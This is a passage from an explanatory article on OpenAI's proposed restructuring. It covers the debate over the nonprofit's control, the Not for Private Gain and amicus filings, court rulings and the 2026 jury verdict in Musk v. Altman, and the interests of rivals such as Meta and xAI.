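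If a charity whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone sold control of a leading AGI developer, it could use the proceeds to buy shares in the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in April 2025, the money would buy a third of the company, which is not enough to decide whether it releases a risky model. The charity could also fund safety research, independent testing and policy work, or start its own AI company, but none of these options would let it order the original company to stop.

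The signatories wrote that buying the same influence was "no longer possible in practice". They gave little argument for this, and there was evidence that money could at least buy a place among the leading developers. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) complained that he had quietly set up xAI in March 2023 and that two years later xAI valued itself at $80 billion. xAI had taken three months to build what was believed to be the world's largest supercomputer. A charity with $100 billion might manage something similar, but it would add another competitor to a race that OpenAI had warned about in its Charter, and it would still have no say over OpenAI.

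Money also has an advantage over control, because it can pay for safety research that could help whichever company gets to AGI first, while a veto over OpenAI affects only OpenAI. Someone who thinks OpenAI is unlikely to be first, or that its board would never use the veto, could reasonably prefer the $100 billion. But this argument requires spending the money on AGI safety, and OpenAI was proposing to spend it on health care, education and science.

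The December plan was also worse than this hypothetical because the nonprofit would have received shares instead of cash. To spend any of their value, it would first have had to sell some of them.

### Did OpenAI need an ordinary structure to compete?

OpenAI argued that it would fall behind without the plan. In its December announcement, it pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. In its April 9 counterclaims, it said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, had taken 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3 and nearly 1.2 million times as much as GPT-1, its 2018 model. It also said it was competing with Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI for chips and researchers.

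OpenAI could offer investors and employees only a capped share of profits, which was less familiar than the ordinary stock all its significant competitors could offer. Recent investors had insisted on ways to withdraw if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. OpenAI concluded that "the mission will be impaired" if someone halted the restructuring, and that companies that did not share the mission would benefit.

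OpenAI's Charter supports this argument. It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective and that advocacy alone would not be enough. A nonprofit has little influence over AGI if it controls a company that others can ignore.

The signatories answered that being competitive helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI gets to AGI before other companies. They did not think OpenAI's record supported that. They cited reports that it had cut time on safety testing, rushed tests to meet a release date, and never given its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised. In their view, OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove.

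They expected OpenAI to bring up China, as it had recently done in a submission to the US government. But OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier. If the aim was for an American company to reach AGI first, the nonprofit could give its researchers, chips and technology to another American company, as the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment already allowed for. The argument is logically correct, though it is hard to imagine any board making such a transfer.

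The signatories' best reply was that OpenAI had not explained why fixing investors' complaints about the profit caps and complicated capital structure required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI's only stated reason was that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. The signatories pointed out that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission, but could not put them first.

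OpenAI's next move suggests they were right about this. On May 5, less than three weeks after the letter, it announced a plan that replaced capped profits with ordinary stock and kept the nonprofit in control. OpenAI still needed a great deal of capital, and wrote that it could not supply "nearly as much AI as the world wants". But it had evidently decided that it could raise the money without ending the nonprofit's control.

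Companies under nonprofit control can also do very well commercially. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) gives the examples of Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, all controlled by foundations. But Fried and Reiter point out that the mission of Novo Nordisk's foundation fits closely with what the company's investors want. OpenAI's mission might require it to delay or give up a very profitable product, so the European examples are only mildly encouraging.

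Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that the signatories did not really address. If only one or two AI companies have leaders who can put the mission before profit, other companies will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up, and the public will gain little from the restraint. This makes control of OpenAI less valuable than it first seems, but perhaps not much less if OpenAI is ahead at the critical time, or if only OpenAI can build a given dangerous system.

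### What the purpose clause allows

The signatories relied heavily on the wording of OpenAI's purpose, which does not mention control. They also quoted only the beginning of the clause, which continues "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". A foundation that made grants to AI researchers would seem to fit that purpose. The certificate of incorporation also lets the nonprofit support work on AI's effects on society and on safety policy.

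Chan Loui said OpenAI seemed to be arguing that the restructuring would change the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. She thought this would be plausible for a charity with a general purpose. But she argued that OpenAI's purpose was "uniquely and very specifically tied to its control" of the business, because overseeing it was the nonprofit's main activity.

This is true of how OpenAI pursued its purpose after 2019, but it is less convincing as a reading of the clause. When OpenAI rewrote the clause in 2020, the nonprofit already controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI could have written control into the purpose but did not. The signatories' argument is stronger without this claim, because control can be a means to the purpose and still be so important that giving it up threatens the purpose.

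If the restructuring did change the purpose, OpenAI would have had to pass a difficult test. Chan Loui and UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz explained the test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). Under a doctrine called cy pres, a court first asks whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court may approve a new purpose that is as near as possible to the old one.

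They thought "impracticable" was the only ground that was even arguable, and that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would probably not persuade a court. Grants for health and education also had little to do with AGI.

But Chan Loui and Horwitz did not go as far as Not for Private Gain. They accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it met three conditions:

- It would have to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control, and enough cash to operate.
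- Most of its board members would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work would have to include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

A year earlier, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) had also written in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit could sell its assets at fair market value and pass the proceeds to another charity. They thought federal tax law would allow this, though Delaware law might not.

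Even prominent critics of the plan disagreed about whether control could ever be sold. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought a well-funded, independent watchdog might be close enough to the original purpose. The signatories thought outside monitoring could not replace the power to block decisions. The law doesn't clearly settle this, and a Delaware court probably would not have wanted to go as far as ruling that no price could ever be enough. Still, the December plan seems to fail even the more lenient test, since it included neither payment for control nor any mention of monitoring AI companies.

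In Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*, Luigi Zingales, an economist who signed the letter, put a simpler objection to Chan Loui. Someone might ask why the change mattered, he said, if the PBC was going to have the same purpose as the charity. It mattered because a PBC's directors have different duties, which would have given the same words much less legal force.

### Was there any control left to lose?

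The board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 complicates the argument against selling control. If the nonprofit's control was already an illusion, selling it at almost any price would be a good deal. Aprill and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the board formed after his return could advance the charity's purpose, or would want to.

An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, argued instead that the structure was legally sound because the independent directors had the final say. It said the clearest evidence was their ability to fire Altman over Microsoft's obvious objection. The board had the authority to remove him, even though it lost the fight that followed.

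The signatories also argued that if OpenAI was breaking its commitments, the answer was to enforce them, though they acknowledged in a footnote that their own list of OpenAI's failings might suggest that the existing structure did not work. They wanted a board with more information, expertise and staff so that it could enforce the commitments, and they cared so much about the attorneys general because they could step in if the board failed to do so.

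This answer is reasonable but incomplete. More staff and better information might help a board notice a problem. They would not stop hundreds of employees from leaving with a popular chief executive, which defeated the board in 2023. Support from an attorney general might make a board braver, but nobody had tried this.

Fried and Reiter worry instead that such a board can do too much. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, which harmed investors. It then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

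Fried and Reiter think something similar happened at OpenAI. Firing Altman nearly destroyed the company, and all but one of the original directors left. Some of the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. This suggests that a board can damage the mission even when it is acting for it.

Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether OpenAI would be better off without such directors. Their evidence also undermines the idea that the board's control was only nominal, because a power that can nearly destroy a company is real, even if it is too crude to use well. The case for keeping that control depends partly on whether OpenAI could give the board smaller powers, such as delaying a single product, that it could use without putting the whole company at risk.

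### The May letter: control in law or in name?

OpenAI's May 5 announcement seemed to give the signatories most of what they wanted. A week later, Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff wrote to the attorneys general again, joined by Whitmer's colleague Vivian Dong. They said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction". But OpenAI had not explained what it meant by control, so Not for Private Gain examined what Delaware law would provide by default and found three gaps.

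The first problem was that electing the PBC's board is not enough to put the mission first. Even if the nonprofit chooses every director, each has a duty to balance profit against the mission. If the directors decide to release a profitable model that might be dangerous instead of delaying it, the nonprofit can fire them. But their replacements will have the same duty and may feel bound to make the same choice.

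The second gap was in the nonprofit's powers. Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the business, so it could run the business directly. By contrast, a controlling shareholder can normally elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions. The group quoted a Delaware ruling that a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". Bloomberg had reported that it was still undecided whether the nonprofit would be able to fire directors.

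The third gap followed from the second, because the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board but have no direct authority over how a PBC's directors balance profit and purpose. If the nonprofit can't make the company do something, the attorneys general can't make it happen by ordering the nonprofit to act. The group also knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

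They asked the two states to require a fix for the duties and one of two fixes for enforcement:

- **Duties:** The PBC's certificate of incorporation should say that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, with shareholders' interests below it.
- **Enforcement through the nonprofit:** OpenAI should give the nonprofit at least the powers it had before, including the power to fire directors and executives, and protect those powers from later amendment or dilution.
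- **Enforcement by other means:** Otherwise, the certificate should set up some other form of oversight that is at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general's.

The old commitment to put the mission first was in an operating agreement that OpenAI had never published in full. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff argued that putting such commitments in a publicly filed certificate would make them public and durable.

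The letter said little about the profit caps, which the new plan explicitly removed, or about who would own AGI. OpenAI had explained that the caps made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many good AGI companies. The group objected that dropping these two commitments could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but it considered an enforceable duty to the mission more important.

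This argument was more practical than the one in April. The group no longer objected to a PBC as such, and it treated control as a set of separate powers that OpenAI could keep or quietly lose. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition's petition and addressed part of the second gap by confirming that the nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors, but the first gap remained.

The two states eventually got a partial fix. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Whitmer, the charitable purpose legally governs decisions about safety and security under the final deal, but not the rest of the business.

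## What did former employees tell the court, and how did the courts rule?

EyesOnOpenAI and Not for Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general because they lacked standing to sue. Elon Musk had a better claim to standing. He co-founded OpenAI, sat on its board until February 2018 and gave it tens of millions of dollars, and he argued that he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a charity. According to Local News Matters, he first sued in a San Francisco state court on February 29, 2024. He dropped that case and filed a bigger one, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court that August.

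Late in 2024 Musk asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until a trial. She could now block the plan within months, and other opponents wanted her to hear from them too. They could file an amicus brief, in which someone who is not a party to a lawsuit offers the court information. Filing one requires the judge's permission but not standing, and an amicus can't call witnesses, demand documents or appeal. It also meant siding, at least formally, with Musk, who ran a competing AI company.

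### The first two briefs

Encode, the AI policy group that later helped organize the Not for Private Gain open letter, filed first, on December 27, 2024, the day OpenAI published its plan. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) describes the group as a youth-led organization with more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Tyler Whitmer, who also later helped organize the letter, signed the brief as Encode's lawyer. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode told the court that no party to the case had written or paid for the brief. OpenAI later pursued that question with subpoenas.

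Encode focused on the public interest, which a judge must weigh when considering an injunction, and left Musk's donations aside. It based much of its argument on OpenAI's own statements. Altman had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode argued that if he meant it, the public had a strong interest in keeping AGI under a charity with a legal duty to put safety first.

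Its most interesting evidence was a text message Altman wrote in October 2022, which OpenAI had published two weeks earlier to use against Musk. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a more drastic power than any of the six safeguards Not for Private Gain later listed. Encode wrote that the nonprofit could not possibly keep this power after the restructuring. This is very probably right, since a shareholder can't normally cancel everyone else's shares. But Altman didn't explain in the message how the board would have used the power, or whether it could have survived a legal challenge from investors.

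Encode also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that OpenAI should not sell at any price. Not for Private Gain made this its main argument four months later. Encode cited OpenAI's advice to investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", because money might matter less after AGI, and Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both were true, Encode reasoned, no payment could make up for losing control of that one event. The argument depends heavily on Altman's statement, which doesn't fit OpenAI's later talk of many good AGI companies.

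Delaware Attorney General Jennings filed her own brief at the end of December. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that she told the court her state was investigating the restructuring. Musk's lawyers replied that the investigation was welcome but late, and that Delaware had already failed as a regulator, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). They added that it could not protect Musk's own interests.

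Deccan Herald (2025) quoted Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, who thought Jennings's brief should make a judge less willing to grant an injunction because it put Delaware on record as watching the deal closely. If he was right, Jennings may have made it harder for Musk and Encode to stop the plan quickly, even though she was one of the two officials critics most wanted to involve. The judge accepted both briefs, but her ruling mentions neither, so it is hard to know whether they had any effect.

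### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers turned down Musk's request for four orders on March 4, 2025. Two concerned competition law and failed mainly because Musk had little admissible evidence or no standing. The third, the one that mattered to other opponents, would have barred OpenAI from taking any step toward a for-profit conversion.

For that, Musk needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) takes him through the usual four-part test:

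| What Musk had to show | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| He would probably win at trial | A "toss-up" |
| Waiting for a trial would cause harm that no one could undo | Yes, if the public's money paid for a conversion to a for-profit |
| Fairness between the two sides favored an injunction | Yes, if a trust existed and OpenAI had breached it |
| An injunction would serve the public | Yes, if a trust existed |

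The first part was a toss-up because Musk had no contract or gift agreement, only emails and social media posts. Some of the emails supported his case. In September 2017 he told his co-founders either to do something on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of such promises. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit, and she concluded that the emails were not enough to meet the high burden for an injunction.

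She then offered to hold a trial on this claim in the fall of 2025, years before the whole case would be ready, because of "the public interest at stake". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Law360 that they would accept (*Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, 2025).

Opponents of the restructuring were pleased with the ruling. Michael Dorff, the UCLA law professor who later co-wrote Not for Private Gain's second letter, called it "a big win for Musk" in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the judge saw potential merit in the claim but needed more evidence. In Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, a former OpenAI employee put Musk's chance of winning on the merits at "definitely over 75%" if the court found that he had standing.

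That estimate looks too high even without hindsight. Three of the judge's four findings assumed that a trust existed, and if a charity is about to break a trust, it isn't surprising that stopping it would be fair and good for the public. In a footnote, the judge accepted Musk's standing for this motion because courts increasingly let people who set up a charitable trust sue over it. Lovely also reported that the judge had left his standing uncertain, but her uncertainty was about whether Musk had set up a trust at all, which is a harder problem to fix.

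OpenAI (2025) was just as selective in the other direction. It welcomed the decision as a "big step closer to putting this ridiculous lawsuit to rest" but didn't mention the toss-up or the offer of an early trial. It also wrote that no conversion of the nonprofit was "in the cards", which was true only in that the nonprofit would continue to exist. Under OpenAI's December plan, the PBC would still run the business.

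Musk's fourth request, about self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, also depended on the attorney general. Under California law, only a charity's current insiders, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorizes can bring such claims. Musk and his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis had both left OpenAI, so they had asked Attorney General Bonta for authorization. He hadn't replied by March. In April his office turned Musk down, writing that it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

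### What the twelve former employees said

On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept a brief supporting Musk's case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had held jobs in AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton and Steven Adler.

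The former employees told the court that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role, NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* reported. Law professors and Encode had already made a similar argument from OpenAI's public documents. The former employees could also describe how OpenAI had talked to its staff about nonprofit control.

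In their brief, the twelve former employees wrote that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit staff, particularly people worried about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some recruits turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would make OpenAI act more responsibly. Altman had stressed the nonprofit's role to staff at a company-wide meeting in late 2020, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

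If this is accurate, the promise helped OpenAI hire researchers whom its competitors also wanted. Some of them joined partly because of a legal structure that OpenAI now planned to drop. Lessig wrote that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who had resigned from OpenAI and was not one of the twelve, said much the same in public: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

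The twelve were especially concerned about the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment. They argued that OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to helping a competitor if shareholders controlled the business, because shareholders would want OpenAI to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety. Encode had asked in December how a company with a duty to seek returns could legally give such help.

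### Markov and the exit agreements

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration about Altman. It concerned the agreements OpenAI required departing employees to sign. These included a lifetime promise not to disparage the company, and employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

Equity can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay, so someone who refused to sign away the right to criticize OpenAI might have to give up much of their savings. The people who knew most about whether the nonprofit really controlled OpenAI therefore had the strongest financial reason to keep quiet about it.

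When the terms became public, Altman denied knowing about them, but documents with his signature then surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, and that he was probably also lying about other important things, including how seriously OpenAI took its Charter. Markov called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people while "providing no real check" on the company's growth.

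Altman's signature is good evidence that he approved the documents, but it doesn't prove that he had read and remembered every term. Drawing a conclusion about the Charter from the exit agreements relies on a judgment of his character rather than evidence about the Charter. Markov's declaration is in some tension with the brief. The twelve former employees asked the court to preserve nonprofit control because it mattered, while Markov wrote that the commitments behind it had never constrained OpenAI. Both could be true if OpenAI had made real promises and broken them, but then keeping the old structure would not have been enough.

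Markov worked for a competitor, which is some reason for caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. In a post on X quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and was about the public interest, which he said required the nonprofit to keep control.

OpenAI did not comment on the filing's statements about Altman. A spokesperson said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The spokesperson added that the business would become a PBC like Musk's xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark about the employees was fair enough, but the comparison did not address their complaint, because neither Anthropic nor xAI had started as a charity and so neither had charitable control to give up. The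 twelve also had not claimed that the nonprofit would disappear.

### Why the judge turned the brief away

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the brief on May 1, in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she needed to resolve.

This follows from what she was deciding. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff a claim, so additional facts don't help. If the former employees' memories mattered later, Musk could call them as witnesses, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them. An amicus brief would have put their account before the judge without cross-examination.

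Encode had done better partly because it filed while the judge was considering an injunction, when she had to weigh the public interest among other factors. The former employees filed five weeks after she had ruled on the injunction.

The former employees' evidence was also poorly suited to Musk's claim, which depended on what Altman and Brockman promised him when he donated. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, and the first of the twelve joined OpenAI in 2018. What OpenAI told its recruits is better evidence of how the company understood its charitable purpose, which was the concern of the attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta. They could read anything people sent them, and six days after the twelve filed, ten former OpenAI staff signed Not for Private Gain's letter to them.

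Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Dodge Musk’s Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025) reported that in the rest of the May order, the judge dismissed claims for false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let claims for fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) proceed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who had acted as local counsel for the former employees, noted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that the surviving claims had only passed a test of plausibility.

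The loss of the fiduciary claims mattered to other opponents because Encode and Not for Private Gain had relied on the special duty that a charity's directors owe to its purpose. Musk's case was now mostly about his own dealings with OpenAI, so even a complete victory for him might not have resolved the groups' main legal question.

### A trial after the deal had closed

The early trial never took place. The Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* reported that the case was instead headed for a two-phase trial beginning in 2026. No court order blocked OpenAI's restructuring, which it completed in October 2025 with conditions from both states.

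OpenAI then used the states' involvement as a defense, arguing in November that Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). Jones had predicted something similar when Delaware first stepped in. But in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury, including the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. She found that Musk had "considerable evidence" of what Microsoft knew (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

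The trial opened in Oakland on April 27 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and make the defendants pay damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Molo questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which Brockman had called the idea of setting up a for-profit without Musk "morally bankrupt".

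OpenAI's lawyers answered that no one had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They argued that Musk's donations (put at $38 million at trial and $44 million in the injunction ruling) had been too general to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent them years ago. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman in 2023, testified about that decision. The trial also revealed executives' outside financial interests, which opponents later raised with the attorneys general. But the judge excluded most evidence and argument about AI safety, the main concern of Encode and many of the former employees. When jurors asked about it, she did not let the lawyers respond. Law360's *OpenAI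 Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her as saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

### Why Musk lost

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours and never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She was already hearing Musk's expert testify about damages when the jury returned.

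The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and that period could start once he knew, or should have known, about the breach. He filed on August 5, 2024, so his claim was on time only if the period began no earlier than August 2021.

The two sides therefore argued over dates. OpenAI said that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so any breach had happened too long ago to sue over. Musk answered that the breach was complete only when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI's profit caps were removed, and that he had not realized what was happening until shortly before that deal. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the question herself because it was a factual dispute.

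The jury believed OpenAI and found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Musk's defense was awkward because he had to argue both that OpenAI's betrayal was obvious to anyone and that he had missed it for years.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that it was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", because it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. The jury made a factual finding about what Musk knew, but not about why he waited. It also did not decide whether his donations created a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman broke one.

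This makes the verdict weak evidence about the legal case against the restructuring. The trial mainly concerned OpenAI's transfer of staff and technology to its subsidiary and its deals with Microsoft, all of which came well before the December 2024 plan. A finding about when one donor learned of a problem also has little bearing on whether an attorney general could bring a case. The verdict did remove a threat to OpenAI, which by then was valued at about $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

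Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes a colleague at Fortune who wrote during the trial that most legal analysts considered Musk's case weak. That view differs sharply from the former employee's 75% estimate, but neither was properly tested because no one ruled on the merits.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). The appeal will probably be difficult, because appeals courts readily correct a judge's reading of the law but rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial, where a court could finally decide whether OpenAI had ever held his money in trust.

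## What did rival companies want, and do their motives matter?

Like Musk, Meta opposed the restructuring. On December 12, 2024, two weeks before OpenAI published its plan, Meta wrote to Attorney General Bonta and urged him to block the restructuring. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models and competes with OpenAI for researchers. Both Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company, stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money. OpenAI often cited these competing interests when it answered its critics, including charities that did not sell AI.

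### Meta's start-up argument

Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024). Meta argued that if OpenAI's approach was legal, people could fund a start-up as a charity, deduct the money from their taxes, and still get an ordinary investor's profits. It predicted many more ventures that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*.

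Meta also asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's past practices as a nonprofit. It endorsed Musk and his fellow plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, as representatives of Californians' interests. The following April, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

Meta was mostly wrong about donors. Someone who gives money to a charity gets a tax deduction but no shares, and a charity that later gave its profits to insiders would break the rule against private inurement. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and received no ownership stake. OpenAI says it offered him equity in its new for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and he turned it down. If the offer was a reward for his donations, it was close to what Meta described, but OpenAI did not give the terms.

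Musk later asked a court for something like an investor's return. In January 2026 he sought between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). That is roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what he had donated. By April he had promised to seek nothing for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He lost the case in May.

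The tax benefit was also fairly small. OpenAI received $137 million in cash donations. At a top federal income tax rate of just under 40%, deducting all of it would have saved the donors about $54 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI raised from investors in October 2024.

A charity's founders and later investors could gain much more than its donors. Suppose two founders need $100 million to start a company. Venture investors would want a share of the company, perhaps a fifth, while donors to a charity would want none. If the founders start a charity instead, and its business is worth $10 billion when it converts, the charity ought to get at least the $2 billion that venture investors would have had. If it gets only $500 million, the other $1.5 billion goes to the founders, the employees and later investors.

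So Meta had a point, but it supports a careful valuation better than a ban. If a charity gets the full price, it ends up about where an early investor would have been, and nobody has profited from its tax status. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta for an independent valuation a few weeks later. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, had answered Meta by promising the nonprofit "full value" for its stake, so both sides agreed that it should get full value but disagreed about how to determine the amount.

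### Co-founder, donor and competitor

Musk had a more personal interest in the charity than Meta did. He helped start OpenAI, co-chaired its board and pledged it $1 billion. He testified at the trial, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

But Musk hadn't always wanted OpenAI to be only a charity. In 2015 he advised his co-founders that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably work better. That structure is quite close to what OpenAI proposed in December 2024.

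In 2017, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, Musk demanded to be its chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board. He told two of them that he needed $80 billion to build a colony on Mars. Altman testified that Musk early on proposed taking 90% of the equity (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, objected that Musk could become a dictator over AGI if he chose to.

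When the others refused, Musk sent an email telling them to go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit, which later became some of his best evidence. He also complained in it that he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". In context, the email looks more like the end of a negotiation over who would own a company than a donor's defense of a charity's purpose. The words are Musk's, but OpenAI chose which emails to quote in its counterclaims, so this is its side of the story.

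Musk set up xAI in March 2023. Days later he supported a call for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI described as an attempt to stall it while he caught up. (Many researchers with no company to protect supported the same pause.)

By early 2025, a rival could benefit from delaying the conversion, even if it lost in court. OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full $40 billion from its funding round, according to KSL's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk, claims harassment*.

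### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, six days after Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments about an injunction, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investment firms, several with large stakes in Musk's other companies. If the board had accepted, for-profit investors led by a competitor would have taken over from the charity. Taylor testified that the offer "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", in which Musk was asking the court to protect OpenAI's charitable status.

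The bid also gave the public a price for what the nonprofit was about to exchange. Altman ran the business and sat on the nonprofit's board, so regulators had some reason to worry that the financial advisors would value the nonprofit's stake too low. If the advisors had valued it at $50 billion, Bonta and Jennings could have asked why the board was accepting about half of what the bidders had offered.

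Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified at the 2026 trial that Altman was "on both sides of the table" and that the bidders wanted to "create a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider, according to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*.

| Figure | What it covered | Share of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
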